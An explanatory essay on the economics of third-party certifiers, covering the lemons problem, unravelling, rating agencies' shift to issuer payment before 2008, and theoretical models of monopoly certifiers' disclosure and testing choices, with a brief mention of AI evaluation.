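# Third-party certifiers, their incentives and the failure of credit ratings in 2008

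## What a certifier does and how rating agencies came to be paid by issuers

A third-party certifier inspects a good and reports on its quality to people who cannot judge it themselves. Credit rating agencies do this for bonds, auditors for company accounts, and testing laboratories for electrical devices. Often the seller pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to please the seller. The best-known failure of such an arrangement came in 2007 and 2008, when securities built from American home loans collapsed in value, many of them soon after the credit rating agencies had given them top ratings. The economic theory of certifiers, much of which predates the crisis, now also applies to companies that develop AI systems and either pay outside evaluators to test them or write the tests themselves.

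*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces third-party certification in the United States to the Chicago Board of Trade, which set up a system for grading wheat in 1848. In 1894 fire insurers founded a bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, that tested electrical fittings for a fee. John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909. Unlike word of mouth and advertising, each certifier measured many products against one standard and reported the results in a form that let buyers compare them.

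### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of why buyers need such help, with used cars as its example. An owner who has driven a car for a year knows whether it is good or a "lemon", American slang for a car that keeps breaking down. A buyer does not know, so good cars and lemons must sell at the same price.

Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, illustrates the argument with a numerical example. A good used car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and a lemon $1,000. Owners would sell a good car for $1,600 and a lemon for $800, so both sides could gain from every sale. Suppose that four cars in ten are lemons. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay the average value, 0.6 × $2,000 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $1,600, which is just enough to persuade owners of good cars to sell. If half the cars are lemons, the average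 drops to $1,500 and the owners of good cars keep them. Buyers can work this out, so they conclude that any car still on offer is a lemon, and the price settles between $800 and $1,000. The $400 gain from selling each good car is lost, even though nobody has lied.

When there are many grades of quality, trade can stop entirely. In Autor's second example, paintings are worth between $0 and $100,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and 50 percent more to buyers. At any price P, only owners who value their paintings at P or less will sell. The paintings on offer are therefore worth an average of P/2 to their owners and 3P/4 to buyers. Buyers would overpay on average at every price, so no paintings are sold, even though every painting of any value is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

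Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem. Guarantees shift the risk of a bad product to the seller, brand names give a disappointed buyer a way to retaliate, and licences certify the skill of doctors and barbers. Guarantees and brands work less well for bonds. A bond is already a promise to pay, so a further promise from the same borrower adds nothing, and an investor may not learn for years that the borrower cannot pay. An outsider who examines the borrower in advance can therefore be very useful.

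### Unravelling

If the owners of the paintings can get a free appraisal that buyers trust, the market recovers completely. Suppose that at first only owners of paintings worth $75,000 or more to them get one. The remaining paintings are worth $37,500 on average to their owners, so buyers will pay $56,250 for a painting without an appraisal. The owner of a $60,000 painting would refuse that price but could prove to a buyer that the painting is worth $90,000, and so gets an appraisal too. Once everyone above $56,250 has done the same, the price of an unappraised painting falls to about $42,190. It keeps falling by a quarter at each step until only the owner of a worthless painting has no reason to get an appraisal, and buyers assume that any unappraised painting is worthless.

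Economists call this process unravelling. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, credit it to Viscusi (1978), Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). If unravelling always occurred, governments would never need to force sellers to disclose anything, because all but the worst would do so voluntarily.

It needs a long list of conditions, though. Dranove and Jin count eight:

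- quality varies along a single, well-defined dimension;
- sellers know their own quality fully, and buyers do not;
- disclosure costs nothing;
- sellers do not react strategically to one another;
- buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality;
- buyers all have the same tastes;
- buyers draw the right conclusion from silence;
- everyone knows what range of quality exists in the market.

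The easiest condition to drop is that appraisal is free. Suppose Autor's appraisal costs $5,000. For a painting worth less than $10,000 to its owner, the fee exceeds the gain from a sale, so the owner does not pay it. Those paintings return to the market for lemons and stay unsold. Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers do not know their own quality, a seller with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one who has no news. Buyers may also fail to read silence as bad news. Dranove and Jin point to restaurants, which have usually kept their hygiene reports to themselves until a law forced them to publish, and to hospital patients, who may go on believing that their own hospital is above average whatever it leaves out.

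A legal duty to disclose does not always fix the failure, because a seller who must publish every result can choose to test less when testing is expensive. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that cuts back its studies of side effects.

Disclosure also requires that sellers can prove what they claim, and in most markets somebody has to check those claims. The unravelling argument assumes that this checker is truthful and costs nothing. An actual certifier considers its own profits when it sets its fee and chooses a disclosure rule. The disclosure rule determines what the certifier publishes, given what it finds.

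### Bonds, ratings and mortgage securities

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its issuer is the firm or public body that creates and sells it. A credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely the issuer is to pay in full and on time, given as a grade on a fixed scale. The usual scales run from AAA, the safest, down to C or D in around 20 steps. Some certifiers use far fewer grades. For example, a firm either holds the ISO 9001 certificate for quality management or does not. The most important cutoff for bond investors is BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, because many large institutions have rules that require them to sell a bond if its rating falls below that.

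Only about half of US municipal bonds are rated when they are issued, according to research that Asseyer and Weksler cite. If unravelling were complete, almost all of them would be. Asseyer and Weksler's explanation, which resembles Dye's, is that a town does not know exactly how it compares with other towns, so investors cannot assume that a town without a rating is hiding poor credit.

The securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis were more complex bonds, which Lynch (2009) defines in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*. A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) is a claim on the payments from a pool of home loans, often thousands of them. The issuer divides the claims on the pool into slices, called tranches, that absorb losses in a set order. A $100 million pool might have a bottom tranche of $5 million, a middle tranche of $15 million and a top tranche of $80 million. If defaults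 cost the pool $12 million, investors in the bottom tranche lose all $5 million, those in the middle lose $7 million, and those at the top lose nothing.

The issuer of a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools other debts, often the lower-ranked tranches of RMBS, and slices the payments again. One such CDO could hold pieces of as many as 200 mortgage securities, so the buyer of a single slice depended on payments from hundreds of thousands of households and had no practical way to examine them. Most buyers were professional institutions, but in judging the loans themselves they were in much the same position as Akerlof's car buyer.

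### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

For their first six decades, the rating agencies were publishers. Moody, and later Poor's Publishing and Standard Statistics (which merged in 1941 to form Standard & Poor's, or S&P), sold ratings to investors in printed manuals and by subscription, an arrangement known as investor-pays. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the agencies began charging issuers instead and let anyone read the ratings for free. Moody's and S&P switched at different times, and economists have since used the gap to test how the change affected ratings.

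Why the agencies switched to charging issuers is still debated. Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, stresses free riding. A rating is useful to people who never paid for it, and by the 1960s an investor could photocopy a friend's manual. Investors can also free ride by watching how a bond's price moves when better-informed people trade it. But prices had been public all along, so this cannot explain when the agencies switched, and cheap copying fits the timing better. Costs were also rising, and the agencies found that subscriptions no longer paid for the staff they needed to cover larger and more complicated markets.

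Copying gave the agencies a reason to charge issuers, but issuers, who had been rated for free for decades, also needed a reason to pay. A common explanation is that the Penn Central railroad gave them one when it went bankrupt in June 1970. Investors were left holding $82 million of its unpaid commercial paper, a form of short-term corporate borrowing that they had treated as safe. They began to doubt other borrowers too, so sound companies had reason to pay for ratings that would reassure them. But if the agencies began charging issuers in the late 1960s, as Bush says, the default can only have sped up a change that was already under way.

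The third possible explanation for the switch to issuer payment is regulation. US bank supervisors had used ratings to restrict which bonds banks could hold since the 1930s, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, wrote the ratings of approved agencies into its capital rules for brokers. An issuer might therefore need a rating even if investors learned nothing from it. The dates fit poorly here too, because the first rule came some thirty years before the switch and the second came a few years after it. The legal need for ratings probably did more to keep issuer payment profitable than to start it. All three explanations can be true, and the evidence does not allow much confidence about how much each one mattered.

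Defenders of the change often mention a further benefit, which is that issuers who hired an agency opened their books to it. Bush notes that under investor-pays, the agencies worked from public information, and their ratings did no better than other measures that drew on the same facts. Access to the issuer's books is a real gain in principle, but it depends on the issuer's cooperation, not on who pays. The Leapfrog Group, which rates American hospitals, also gets its data from the hospitals it rates.

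Issuers could easily afford the fees. Bush cites an estimate of about $1 billion in fees for several trillion dollars of rated debt. By 2011 issuers were paying for 99 per cent of the outstanding ratings from SEC-approved agencies, and only a few small firms, such as Egan-Jones, earned their income from subscribers.

The ratings market is among the most concentrated in finance. Moody's, S&P and Fitch, the first three agencies to win SEC approval, accounted for 95.1 per cent of outstanding bond ratings in 2019. S&P Global alone had more than a million ratings outstanding at the end of 2024 and rated $4.9 trillion of new debt that year. The staff report from SEC (2025) finds that the large agencies are still far ahead overall, though among smaller agencies AM Best has the most ratings of insurers, and DBRS and KBRA have a meaningful share in asset-backed securities. Akerlof had warned that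 institutions that solve the lemons problem cannot be small and numerous, so "concentrations of power" can develop, with bad effects of their own.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Critics of the rating agencies usually object to the fee that issuers pay. But when the agencies changed who paid them, they also changed who picks the certifier. Arguments about conflicts of interest often treat payment, selection and control over what the public sees as one issue. The arrangements below differ on all three.

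| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the certifier | Who decides what is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond manual, before about 1970 | Investors | Investors, by subscribing; the agency picks which bonds to rate | The agency |
| Public rating under issuer-pays | The issuer | The issuer | The agency, though an issuer who expects a poor grade can go elsewhere |
| Private rating | Usually the issuer | Usually the issuer | The contract, which restricts circulation |
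| Restaurant hygiene inspection | Usually the local authority | The local authority | The restaurant, unless the law requires posting |

Vehicle emissions tests show why it matters who chooses the certifier as well as who pays. In many American states, drivers choose and pay a private garage to certify that their car meets pollution limits. A garage with a reputation for easy passes attracts more customers, and Dranove and Jin cite evidence that inspectors may pass failing cars for that reason. If the state assigned drivers to garages at random and kept the fee the same, drivers would still pay, but leniency would no longer bring in business.

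Payment by buyers does not guarantee an honest report either. Large investors may prefer an agency that is slow to downgrade, because a downgrade below investment grade can force them to sell at a loss.

Private ratings are paid for but not published, and the market for them has grown along with lending outside the public bond markets. SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) describes how an agency gives such a rating only to the issuer or a handful of other parties. American insurance regulators nonetheless use these ratings to work out how much capital an insurer must hold against the asset, so a rating can have legal effect even though almost nobody outside the deal can check it.

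## Why a monopoly certifier can profit by revealing almost nothing

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, replaced the free, truthful checker of the unravelling argument with a monopoly that is also truthful but sets its fee and disclosure rule to maximise its profit. He found that in a range of markets the monopoly earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

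### The model

One seller owns a good and knows its quality, meaning what the good is worth to a buyer. Two buyers know only the range of possible qualities and how likely each one is. The seller cannot prove anything without the certifier's help. Guerra (2001), in *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency*, sets out the order of events:

1. The certifier announces a flat fee and a disclosure rule, and must keep to both.
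2. The seller decides whether to pay.
3. If the seller pays, the certifier discovers the quality of the good, at no cost to itself.
4. Buyers see the fee, the rule, whether the seller paid, and whatever the rule requires the certifier to publish.
5. The two buyers bid against each other.

Competition between buyers pushes the price up to the average quality they expect, given what they have seen. The certifier's disclosure rule can be to reveal the exact quality, a grade, only whether the quality meets a single pass mark, or nothing at all.

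Suppose that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the seller has no other use for the good. Without a certifier, every good sells for 1/2. Akerlof's problem does not arise, because even the owner of a perfect good would rather take 1/2 than keep it. Since every good already sells, a certifier can only redistribute money. Quesada and Peyrache make the same point in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission* for any market of this kind whose buyers are risk neutral, meaning that they care about average quality and do not mind uncertainty.

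### Full disclosure at a flat fee

If a certifier publishes the exact quality of any good whose seller pays a fee F, sellers of good products pay and sellers of poor ones do not. A seller whose good has some cutoff quality x is indifferent between paying and not paying. Goods without a certificate then range in quality from 0 to x and sell for their average, x/2, while a seller at the cutoff who pays earns x − F. Setting x − F equal to x/2 gives x = 2F. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) derives the same cutoff.

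A share 1 − 2F of sellers therefore pays the fee F, and the certifier earns F(1 − 2F). Its profit is highest at a fee of 1/4, when half the sellers pay and it earns 1/8.

Some sellers who pay for a certificate would be better off if the certifier had never existed. Before the certifier arrived, a seller with a good of quality 0.6 got 0.5. Now the seller can get 0.6 with a certificate, or 0.35 after the fee, and only 0.25 without one. Paying is the better choice, but only because other sellers' certificates have lowered the price of uncertified goods. Only sellers with goods above 0.75 gain from the certifier's arrival.

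### The empty certificate

Now suppose the certifier charges 1/2 and publishes only the fact that the seller paid, and buyers assume that any good without this certificate is worthless. A seller who refuses to pay gets nothing. A seller who pays has the same certificate as everybody else, sells the good for the average quality of 1/2, and gives the whole amount to the certifier. Paying is no worse than refusing, and a fee of 0.49 would make it slightly better. So every seller pays, and buyers learn nothing new. The certifier earns 1/2, which is the entire value of the market and four times what it earns from full disclosure.

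The certifier earns more by disclosing less because it charges every seller the same fee. A certificate that reveals exact quality is worth a great deal to the best sellers and nothing to the worst, so a fee low enough to attract middling sellers leaves the best with most of their gain. A certificate that reveals nothing about quality is worth 1/2 to every seller, so the certifier can charge 1/2 and capture its full value. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that if the fee could vary with the result, the certifier could disclose everything and earn the same profit.

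In Guerra's general formula, the fee equals the average quality minus the lowest possible quality. If goods ranged only from 0.8 to 1, with an average of 0.9, the certifier could charge no more than 0.1. Sellers pay to avoid having their goods mistaken for the worst, so they pay less when the worst is close to the average.

### What buyers presume about uncertified goods

When every seller pays, buyers never see an uncertified good, so their presumption that such a good is worthless can look arbitrary. Celik and Strausz (2026) defend it in *Informative Certification*. At a fee of 1/2, no seller profits from paying, so the seller of a worthless good loses nothing by staying out. If that seller does stay out, the only uncertified good is worthless, as buyers presume. Removing a single quality from a continuous range changes neither the average quality nor the certifier's profit.

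Other beliefs are just as consistent. If buyers expect no seller to pay, they value an uncertified good at 1/2, so no seller has a reason to buy an empty certificate and the certifier earns nothing. If buyers instead expect only the better half of sellers to pay, and they do, certified goods sell for 3/4 and uncertified ones for 1/4. The difference exactly covers the fee, and the certifier earns 1/4. Each of these is an equilibrium, a combination of choices and beliefs in which nobody gains by acting differently and the beliefs match what people do.

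Guerra reports that Lizzeri found an equilibrium in which everyone pays for the empty certificate. The model also has an equilibrium without certification if the fee is too high. Later theorists have handled the choice among equilibria in different ways. Celik and Strausz let the certifier select the equilibrium along with its prices, and Harbaugh and Rasmusen exclude cases in which nobody applies because buyers would think badly of any applicant. In *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020), Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues instead ask how much revenue a certifier can guarantee itself whichever equilibrium occurs. Sellers in their model don't initially know their own quality. Schemes that could capture nearly all the surplus also have an equilibrium with almost no revenue, and a cautious certifier prefers a noisy test with a continuous range of scores.

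The uniform example has a similar trade-off. Full disclosure at a fee of 1/4 has only one equilibrium, so the profit of 1/8 is safe. The empty certificate may bring in 1/2 or nothing, depending on a presumption the certifier does not control. I therefore read the profit of 1/2 as a monopoly's best case.

### The minimum standard

An empty certificate is no longer the certifier's best choice if some goods do harm. If quality is spread evenly from −1/2 to 1, a third of goods are worth less than nothing to their buyers, as an unsafe product might be. Without a certifier, every good, including the harmful ones, sells at the average quality of 1/4. An empty certificate would earn the certifier 1/4.

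The certifier can do better with a pass mark at zero. Two thirds of goods pass, their average quality is 1/2, and the certifier charges 1/2 for the certificate. It earns 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which is all the value that trade in these goods could create. With a pass mark of k and the fee adjusted to match, profit is (1 − k²)/3, which is greatest when k is zero. Raising the mark excludes sellers who would have paid, and lowering it admits harmful goods that reduce what buyers will pay for the rest.

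Full disclosure at a flat fee is worse here for both the certifier and the market. The best fee is again 1/2, but only sellers with goods worth more than 1/2 pay it, so the certifier's profit is 1/6. The remaining goods range from −1/2 to 1/2 and are worth nothing on average, so buyers will not pay for them and the useful ones go unsold. With the pass mark, buyers buy all the useful goods and none of the harmful ones. Lizzeri, as quoted by Pollrich and Strausz, writes that the certifier reveals only "the minimal amount necessary to induce efficient trading behavior".

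The certifier may even create a market. If quality ran from −1 to 1/2, the average good would be harmful, so nobody would buy anything without a certifier. A pass mark at zero would let the best third of goods sell for 1/4 each. The certifier would keep the whole gain of 1/12, but nobody would be worse off.

### Keeping to the announced rule

The certifier can earn these profits only if sellers and buyers trust it to keep to its rule once it has the money, but it has reasons to break that rule.

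One temptation for the certifier is to reveal more than it promised. After every seller has paid for an empty certificate, the owner of a good worth 0.9 would pay again to have that figure published. Selling this extra service for 1/4 would bring in another 1/8, by the same arithmetic as before. But buyers would then value any good whose certificate lacked a figure at only 1/4, and sellers who foresaw this would pay only 1/4 for the empty certificate. The certifier would earn 3/8 in total, less than the 1/2 it could have earned by committing to reveal nothing more.

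The more familiar temptation is to pass goods that should fail. If the certifier in the market with a pass mark at zero secretly passes everything, it collects 1/2 from every seller, and its profit rises from 1/3 to 1/2 for as long as buyers do not notice. Buyers then pay 1/2 for goods worth 1/4 on average.

Withholding information affects buyers differently from misreporting it. A buyer who knows that a certificate reveals nothing pays the average price for an average good, so gains on some purchases offset losses on others, whereas a buyer who trusts a false certificate loses on average. Lizzeri's theorem is about withholding, so it gives no reason to expect rating inflation, and a finding that ratings were inflated would not confirm it.

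Withholding information can even make misreporting less likely. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, study a certifier that serves a new producer in each period, can take bribes, and loses all future business if buyers discover a false certificate. Under full disclosure, a producer with a bad product would pay up to the whole price difference between good and bad for a favourable report. A noisier disclosure rule reduces the difference in value between certificates, so the largest possible bribe is smaller, and it falls to zero if certificates reveal nothing. A certifier that puts enough weight on future profits can disclose everything and stay credible, but one that is somewhat less patient can stay credible only by revealing less.

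### A second certifier

Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. The uniform example, with quality from 0 to 1, suggests why. Suppose one certifier sells the empty certificate for 1/2 and a rival offers to publish exact quality for 0.1. After paying the fee, the owner of a good worth 0.9 gets nothing with the old certifier but 0.8 with the rival. Every seller with a good worth more than 0.1 has a reason to switch. As the good sellers leave, the empty certificate becomes a sign of poor quality, and buyers will no longer pay 1/2 for a good that carries it.

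The old certifier could keep some business by cutting its fee to 0.05 and serving only goods worth less than 0.1, which sell for 0.05 on average. That would earn it 0.005. It would earn far more by copying its rival and publishing exact quality for 0.09. The rival then has to undercut it, and the fee falls towards zero. At a fee of zero, the conditions for unravelling hold again and every seller discloses.

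A few competitors may not be enough to bring about full disclosure, because as long as the fee for it stays above zero, a certifier can make some money by grouping weak sellers under a vague certificate. Dranove and Jin conclude from several models that, short of perfect competition, having more than one certifier does not produce full information. In later models where issuers can choose among agencies, competition makes ratings worse.

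### Buyers who already know something

Lizzeri assumes that buyers can learn about the good only from the certifier. Guerra instead lets buyers form their own noisy estimate of quality from gossip, advertising or published accounts, and a seller without a certificate can sell at a price based on that estimate. The certifier then does best by issuing ordered grades, like hotel stars or the notches of a bond rating.

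A pass mark mostly helps sellers who are close to it. When a seller passes, buyers can rule out any quality below the mark. Without the certificate, they might have placed a barely passing seller below the mark, but they would already have thought well of an excellent one. A certifier with one low pass mark therefore has little to offer the best sellers and needs additional, higher marks to serve them.

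Guerra also describes what happens if good borrowers can raise money elsewhere. Suppose a rating agency certifies only that a company is not a terrible risk, and fully informed investors would charge the certified companies between 0 and 4 percentage points more than the government pays to borrow. If investors cannot tell the companies apart, they charge them all 2 points extra. Any company that can get a bank loan or raise equity more cheaply leaves the bond market. The average risk of the rest goes up, investors charge 3 points, and more companies leave, until only the riskiest remain. The agency could win some of them back by adding a second grade.

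The seller's other options also matter in Pollrich and Strausz's model. If owners of better goods also get more value from keeping them, as in Akerlof's market, a certificate that reveals nothing is no longer enough to make all of them sell. The certifier can still take all the gains from trade with a flat fee, but its rule has to mix some good sellers with bad ones in carefully chosen proportions. The finding that a monopoly withholds information therefore holds more generally than the finding that it reveals almost nothing.

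### Sellers who choose their quality

The empty certificate fails when sellers choose the quality of their product. No seller would spend money on quality that the certificate does not reveal, so every good would be worthless and the certifier would earn nothing. In *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) find that the certifier has to reveal enough to make quality worth producing. The market works better with a certifier than without one, but sellers still produce less quality than they would if buyers were fully informed.

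McClure (2015), in lecture slides on the paper, gives the formula for how much quality falls. Suppose that sellers differ in skill, t, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that making a good of quality q costs q²/2 + (1 − t)q. If buyers could see quality, a seller of skill t would make a good of quality t, and average quality would be 1/2. Under the certifier's most profitable scheme, sellers with skill below 1/2 produce nothing and the others make goods of quality 2t − 1. A seller with skill 0.8 then makes a good of quality 0.6, and average quality falls to 1/4.

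The certifier discourages less skilled sellers to charge more skilled ones more. A skilled seller can always make a cheaper product and pay a lower fee, which limits what the certifier can charge for the better product. Reducing what less skilled sellers produce makes this option less attractive. In the 1997 version of the paper, *A monopolistic market for certification*, Albano and Lizzeri show that the resulting quality is what a single dominant buyer would have chosen.

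Quality can be low here even when the certifier's reports are exact. The certifier can publish exact quality and charge a fee that rises with it, so that sellers keep only part of the reward for improving. Or it can charge a flat fee and publish quality only some of the time, more often for better products. Profits and quality are the same in both cases. A regulator who forced such a certifier to publish everything, but left it free to set its fees, would therefore not raise quality.

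### Comparing the theorem with real certificates

Rating agencies publish about twenty grades, so the minimum-standard result does not describe them directly. The history of the grades does not fit the result well either. Guerra reports that Fitch, S&P and Moody's started subdividing their main grades in 1973, 1974 and 1982 respectively. Issuers had begun to pay for ratings by then, and Lizzeri's model implies that this should have made reports coarser.

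Investors also don't seem to presume that unrated bonds are worthless, since they buy many unrated municipal bonds. Rating fees are a tiny fraction of the debt rated, far less than the difference in value between an average bond and the worst one, which a certifier in Lizzeri's model would charge. Guerra's assumptions seem closer to the truth, since investors can read a company's accounts for themselves and companies can borrow elsewhere.

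Pass-or-fail labels look more like Lizzeri's certificates. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, typically keeps its detailed test results confidential. But a coarse label is weak evidence of a profit motive. Harbaugh and Rasmusen counted 363 environmental labelling schemes, of which non-profits ran 209 and for-profit companies 42. Among the 174 voluntary labels in richer countries for which they found grading data, 5 gave exact scores or more than a few levels, as did all 5 of the mandatory labels.

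They argue that the pattern arises because a coarser label attracts more firms. Suppose applying for a label takes time and trouble worth 0.4 to a firm, and quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the label shows exact scores, only firms above 0.8 apply, and the public learns little about the rest. If it shows only whether a firm reached a pass mark of 1/2, half of all firms apply. The average squared error in the public's estimates of quality falls from about 0.043 to 0.021, even though the certifier reveals less of what it measured. A certifier that aimed only to inform the public would therefore choose the coarser label.

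For mortgage securities, the least realistic assumption seems to be that the seller knows the good's exact quality. The issuer may know more about the loans than investors do, but it cannot know how many borrowers will default.

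## Certifiers that produce information nobody had before

The sellers in Lizzeri's model know exactly how good their products are, so the certifier can only pass on what the seller already knows. Many real sellers know less. The owner of a used car may have a fair idea of its reliability but has probably never measured its exhaust emissions, and an AI developer may be unsure what its own model can do. Certification can then give buyers two kinds of information. Soft information is what the seller already knows and can reveal only through choices, such as whether to pay for an inspection. Hard information is new, checkable evidence that the inspection produces, such as an emissions reading.

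Celik and Strausz find that a monopoly certifier would reveal everything the seller knows but produce too little new evidence, even if testing were free.

### Selling what the seller already knows

In their main example, a good is of either high or low quality. The seller does not know which, but knows the chance that quality is high. This chance varies from seller to seller and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Buyers know only that range.

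Buyers also choose how much to buy, and they want 2 units of a high-quality good but only 1 unit of a low-quality one. In the right quantity, a high-quality good is worth 1 and a low-quality good is worth 0. An unsure buyer compromises on quantity and loses some of the value. If the chance of high quality is one half, the buyer takes 1.5 units and values them at 1/4. A buyer who knew the quality in advance would value the good at 1/2 on average. In general, an unsure buyer values a good with a chance θ of high quality at θ². Better information therefore creates value here, whereas in the uniform version of Lizzeri's model it only redistributed money.

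If every seller buys an empty certificate, buyers put the chance of high quality at 1/2 and the certifier can charge the whole 1/4. It earns a little more, 9/32, by raising the fee to 3/8, because sellers with less than a 1/4 chance of high quality then stay out, and buyers can infer that any seller with a certificate has at least that chance.

A menu of empty certificates, one at every price from 0 to 1, does better still. A seller with chance θ picks the one that costs θ². Buyers can see what the seller paid. They infer that a seller who paid 0.64 has a chance of 0.8, and they pay 0.64 for the good, which leaves the seller with no profit. A seller with a chance of 0.3 would also make no profit by buying that certificate, so has no reason to pretend. The certifier earns the average of θ², which is 1/3, and buyers learn everything the sellers knew, even though the certifier tests nothing.

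This scheme looks fragile because sellers are indifferent among all the certificates. The certifier can fix that by adding a small random chance of a real test, with a higher chance for more expensive certificates. Sellers with better prospects gain more from a test, so each seller strictly prefers the certificate intended for it, and the certifier gives up almost nothing.

Buyers' beliefs are a more serious weakness. If buyers treat every choice except the middle certificate as a sign of the worst quality, all sellers choose the middle one and buyers learn nothing. Celik and Strausz exclude this outcome because separating the sellers would leave the certifier better off and nobody worse off. But the certifier cannot control what buyers believe, so the profit of 1/3, like the earlier profit from an empty certificate, is a best case.

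### Why testing reduces the certifier's profit

A perfect test of every good would raise the total value from 1/3 to 1/2. A seller whose good has a chance θ of being high quality earns θ on average from such a test, so a seller with θ near zero would pay almost nothing for it. If the certifier charged one price and wanted every seller to take the test, that price would have to be zero.

Suppose instead that the certifier sells the test for 1/2 and keeps the menu of empty certificates for sellers with a chance below 1/2. A seller with a chance of 0.8 pays 1/2, earns 0.8 on average and keeps 0.3. The certifier would like to charge this seller 0.8, but the seller could then pose as one with a chance of 1/2 and buy the cheaper test. The 0.3 is an information rent, which the seller keeps because the certifier cannot observe what the seller knows.

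A better seller profits from posing as a weaker one only if the weaker seller gets an informative test. With an uninformative certificate, the better seller would get the weaker seller's price and gain nothing. An informative test reveals the true quality, and the better seller is more likely to get a good result. So whenever the certifier gives weaker sellers such a test, it has to let all the better sellers keep more money.

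In this example, testing raises total value by 1/12, but the better sellers keep 1/8 in rents. The certifier earns 1/4 from the tests and 1/24 from the menu, or about 0.29 in total, compared with 0.33 if it tests nobody. If it also tests sellers with a chance of 0.4, it must cut the test's price to 0.4 for everyone, and its profit falls to about 0.26. Celik and Strausz show that less informative tests also lose money here, so the certifier does best by testing nobody.

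### When a monopoly does test

The certifier tests too little throughout the model, though it doesn't always avoid testing entirely, as it does in this example. It does some testing when mistakes about quality do more harm. If an unsure buyer values a good at θ³ instead of θ², the certifier sells a perfect test to sellers whose chance of high quality is above 3/4 and weaker tests to the others. A weaker test sometimes proves that a good is low quality and otherwise raises buyers' estimate a little, for example from 0.3 to 0.4. The total value is then about 0.36, compared with 0.5 under full testing. The certifier also does some testing if sellers with good prospects are rarer, since fewer of them can then claim a rent.

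The finding depends on a ban on fees that vary with the test result. Without the ban, the certifier could test everything perfectly, charge only for favourable certificates and keep the entire value. Regulators often prohibit such fees because a certifier paid this way has a reason to manipulate the results.

It also depends on the seller's private knowledge. Suppose sellers know no more than buyers, so everyone puts the chance of high quality at 1/2. A seller could then get 1/4 for an untested good and 1/2 on average for a tested one. The certifier would charge 1/4 for a perfect test, and every seller would buy it. The certifier would earn less than 1/3, but no value would be wasted.

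Celik and Strausz suggest that their result can explain inflated ratings, because a certifier that tests too little gives good and bad products the same grade. This explanation seems doubtful because buyers in the model know how little a certificate means, which is also why inflation does not follow from Lizzeri's theorem.

### Testing some sellers or all of them

Asseyer and Weksler study sellers who initially know nothing about the quality of their goods. A seller can hide the test result, and buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller took the test. Serving each seller costs the certifier a small amount, and a seller who doesn't sell can keep the good.

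Suppose that quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and that owners value a good at 80 percent of what it is worth to buyers. The average good is then worth 0.5 to a buyer and 0.4 to its owner. If every seller takes an exact test, unravelling leads buyers to assume that an unlabelled good is worthless. A seller without a test would therefore keep the good, which is worth 0.4 to its owner on average. With a test, the seller can expect to sell it for 0.5, so the certifier can charge up to 0.1.

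The certifier can do better by charging 0.18, a fee at which only five sellers in nine buy the test. Unlabelled goods now sell for 0.4, because most of them are merely untested. A seller who gets a bad result can sell without a label at that price, which makes the test more valuable. Sellers who buy it receive the true quality if it is above 0.4 and 0.4 otherwise, or 0.58 on average. The certifier's revenue, averaged over all sellers, is still 0.1, but it serves fewer of them, so this fee is its best choice if serving a seller costs anything at all.

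A regulator who wants prices to reflect quality as closely as possible would choose a less precise test, even if the certifier still sets the fee. In this example, the test would report exact quality above 0.8 and give all other goods the same low grade. These low-grade goods are worth 0.4 on average, which is no less than an untested seller gets from keeping the good. The certifier therefore no longer gains from letting some sellers conceal their quality by skipping the test. It charges 0.1 and every seller takes the test. The average squared gap between price and quality falls from about 0.053 to 0.043.

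Harbaugh and Rasmusen arrive at a similar scheme from the opposite assumption, that sellers know exactly how good their products are. They prove that exact grading is never best for a certifier that wants only to inform the public. The best scheme is either a single pass mark or an "honours" scheme, which gives middling products a plain pass and publishes exact scores for the top ones.

In the earlier example with an application cost of 0.4, an honours scheme gives a plain pass to products that score between 0.4 and 0.8, and exact scores to those above that. This roughly halves the error that a pass mark leaves, from 0.021 to 0.011. Coarse grades can also attract applicants when exact grades would attract none. In an example where better products are more common than worse ones, exact grading attracts no applicants once the cost exceeds 1/3, whereas a pass mark can attract some at any cost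 below 2/3.

Asseyer and Weksler compare credit ratings, which have many grades but cover only about half of US municipal bonds, with Energy Star, a US government label for efficient appliances. Energy Star has two levels of award and covers 96 percent of the American dishwasher market. The contrast fits their theory, but it fits Harbaugh and Rasmusen's at least as well, since a dishwasher manufacturer presumably knows how much electricity its machines use. Asseyer and Weksler's theory also explains low coverage better than it explains fine grades. In the example above, a pass mark at 0.4 would earn the certifier as much as the exact test.

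### Noisy scores and separate reports

Asseyer and Weksler assume that sellers and buyers settle on the equilibrium that is best for the certifier. *How to Sell Hard Information* instead assumes the equilibrium that is worst for the certifier, and lets the certifier charge one fee for running a test and another for publishing the result.

In its simplest example, an asset is worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the seller does not know which. The certifier runs an accurate test for free and charges to publish the result. If buyers expect sellers to stay silent, an unlabelled asset sells for 1/2, so proof that it is worth 1 adds only 1/2 to the price. The certifier must therefore charge slightly less than 1/2 to ensure that sellers with good results publish them. Half of all assets are good, so it earns about 1/4 on average.

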